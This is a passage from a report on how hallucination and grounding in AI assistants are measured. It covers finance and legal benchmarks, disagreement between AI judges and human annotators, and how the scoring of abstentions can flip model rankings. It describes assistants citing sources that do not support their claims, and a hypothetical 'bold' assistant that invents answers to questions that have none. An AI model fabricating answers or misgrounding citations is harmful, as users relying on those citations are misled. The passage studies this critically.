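People disagreed with the AI judge about wrong-company claims. Two annotators working together labelled 102 claims and matched the judge on 76, no more than chance would explain (kappa was −0.04). In 18 of the 26 disagreements, the annotators accepted a claim because the page supported it, although the written rule counted it as a wrong-company error. Gibba and colleagues report the comparison as a failed check of the judge. A second AI judge agreed with the first on 98% of the same claims, but it followed the same instructions and may have the same biases.

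The result for Konexium is nonetheless hard to dispute, because anyone can see that an answer names a different firm. Gibba and colleagues also had reason to want their own product to do well. The 98% for the simple systems needs more caution, because their prompt required a source for every value and allowed blanks. The answers were also short facts, such as a city or a website, and nothing in the test resembled the €24,000 fee.

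Extra search steps greatly raised accuracy in the Microsoft experiment on company filings, but Konexium took more steps than its rivals and did worse. The number of steps a product takes is evidently a poor guide to how well it supports its answers.

### Citations in finance and law

*FORCE-Bench* (Pauli, Panda and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft test published in July, is closer to daily office work. Of its 251 finance tasks, 100 are questions about unpaid invoices, customer balances and similar records in an invented company's accounting system. Another 126 are questions about the finances of public companies, and 25 are requests for a full report on a company.

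GPT-5.2 scored each response against a list of criteria, such as whether the balance matches the record, and could give partial credit. The table shows three of the eight scores, each out of a maximum of 1.

| System | Accuracy | Citations | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent for Microsoft 365 Copilot | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
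| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

Accuracy is measured only on the accounting questions, which have definite answers. Answers can earn partial credit, so a score of 0.77 does not mean that 77% of them were right.

The citation score measures whether the response names a source that someone could trace. For a question about a public company, naming Bloomberg or "company filings" can be enough. On the company reports, every system scored 0.99 or 1.00. The hosting answer would also score well by this measure, since seven of its eight claims have a citation, including the invented claim. Groundedness is closer to support as this report defines it. It measures whether the retrieved material supports a claim or whether the claim can reasonably be inferred from it, so in principle it gives credit for derived claims.

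The groundedness scores can't be compared fairly. On two of the three types of task, the test did not capture the text that the Claude models had retrieved, so their scores fell close to zero. Pauli and colleagues warn that these low scores do not necessarily indicate factual errors. Claude Opus 4.7 also had no recorded searches on at least half of the questions about public companies. It may have answered from parametric memory, or the software may have failed to record its searches.

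The other scores also favour Microsoft's agent, for reasons that Pauli and colleagues acknowledge. Its developers improved the agent while building the test, and used the results to expand the questions. The rival models also had only 60 seconds for most tasks and used low reasoning-effort settings. GPT-5.5's accuracy was 0.26 higher with a limit of 300 seconds, though the paper is inconsistent about whether the reasoning effort also changed. Companies can use the test as a list of things to measure, and Microsoft has published the questions and software, but the results are weak evidence that the Finance Agent is better than its rivals.

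In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put about 200 questions to three legal research products: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They called an answer misgrounded if the source cited for a key statement did not support it, and ungrounded if a key statement had no citation. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded. The products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions.

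Those figures describe products from 2024 and are out of date, but the category is still useful. In the hosting answer, the predicted waiver and the invented one are both misgrounded, while the remark about several weeks is ungrounded. A misgrounded claim is more dangerous because the citation makes it look as though someone could confirm it. It can also be true, as when a lawyer cites the wrong case for a correct rule. The lawyer still has a problem in court, but counting only false statements would miss the error.

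### Why a model can rank well on one test and badly on another

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average on FACTS but was not among the top 25 models on Vectara's new leaderboard. GPT-5.2 led the FACTS grounding test in March 2026 but ranked below GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on *XL-DocBench*. These results are compatible because the tests differ in almost everything that affects a score.

| Test | What fails | Inference | Abstention | Judge |
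|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara's leaderboard | A summary with a low score | Forbidden | Left out of the rate | HHEM |
| FACTS grounding | A response with one ungrounded claim | Prompts avoid it | Evasive responses fail | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 |
| FORCE-Bench groundedness | Nothing outright, since scores are partial | Allowed if reasonable | Part of a separate score for relevance | GPT-5.2 |
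| *XL-DocBench* | A wrong final answer | Often necessary | Right only if there is no answer | Fixed rules |
| *Attribute or Abstain* | A claim without support or about the wrong company | Rarely necessary | Has its own scores | gpt-6.1-sol |

How a test scores abstentions can by itself reverse a ranking. Suppose two assistants each get 100 questions, 80 of which have an answer in the documents. The cautious one answers 50 of those 80 correctly and abstains on the other 50 questions. The bold one answers all 100. It gets 76 right and four wrong, and invents answers to the 20 that have none.

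| Assistant | Wrong answers as a share of all answers given | Right responses, including correct abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0% | 70% |
| Bold | 24% | 76% |

The cautious assistant scores better on the first measure, which excludes abstentions, like Vectara's rate. The bold one scores better on the second, which resembles the *XL-DocBench* score. Which assistant is better depends on the work. For questions about refund terms, 24 wrong answers in 100 would be unacceptable. But people looking for old project notes would soon stop using an assistant that declines to answer 30 questions it could have answered.

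A model that readily connects facts may do better on questions about long reports, which often take several steps to answer, but this habit counts against it in a test that forbids inference. That could be one reason several reasoning models did badly on Vectara's leaderboard. The length of their summaries might explain it equally well, and the published rates do not show which explanation is right.

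### Questions to ask about an advertised rate

A vendor that advertises a hallucination rate of, say, 2% should be able to answer the following questions.

1. What is it 2% of? If it is the share of claims, the share of answers with an error could be several times higher.

2. What counted as unsupported? The vendor should provide the labelling guide and explain how the test treated calculations, true statements from outside the documents, and claims about the wrong contract or company.

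3. Did the assistant have to find the documents? A rate from a test that supplies the right page leaves out search errors.

4. What happened to abstentions? The buyer needs to know how many questions had no answer, how often the assistant abstained on those, and how often it abstained on the rest.

5. How long were the answers, and how complete? A low rate may come from an assistant that writes two cautious sentences.

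6. Who or what was the judge? If it was a model, the vendor should give its error rates against human labels on similar documents. A 2% rate is nearly meaningless if the judge wrongly flags 3% of sound answers or misses half the faulty ones.

7. Which version did the vendor test, when, and with what settings? The time limit matters as well, because a product that needs five minutes for its best answers may be no use in a help window.

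8. Did the developers use the test while building the product? If so, the buyer should ask for results on questions they had not seen.

9. Will the vendor allow a trial on the buyer's own documents? Even 100 questions, with some unanswerable ones and some outdated contracts among them, would be more informative than a rank on a public leaderboard. The buyer should choose the questions and keep them from the vendor until the trial begins.
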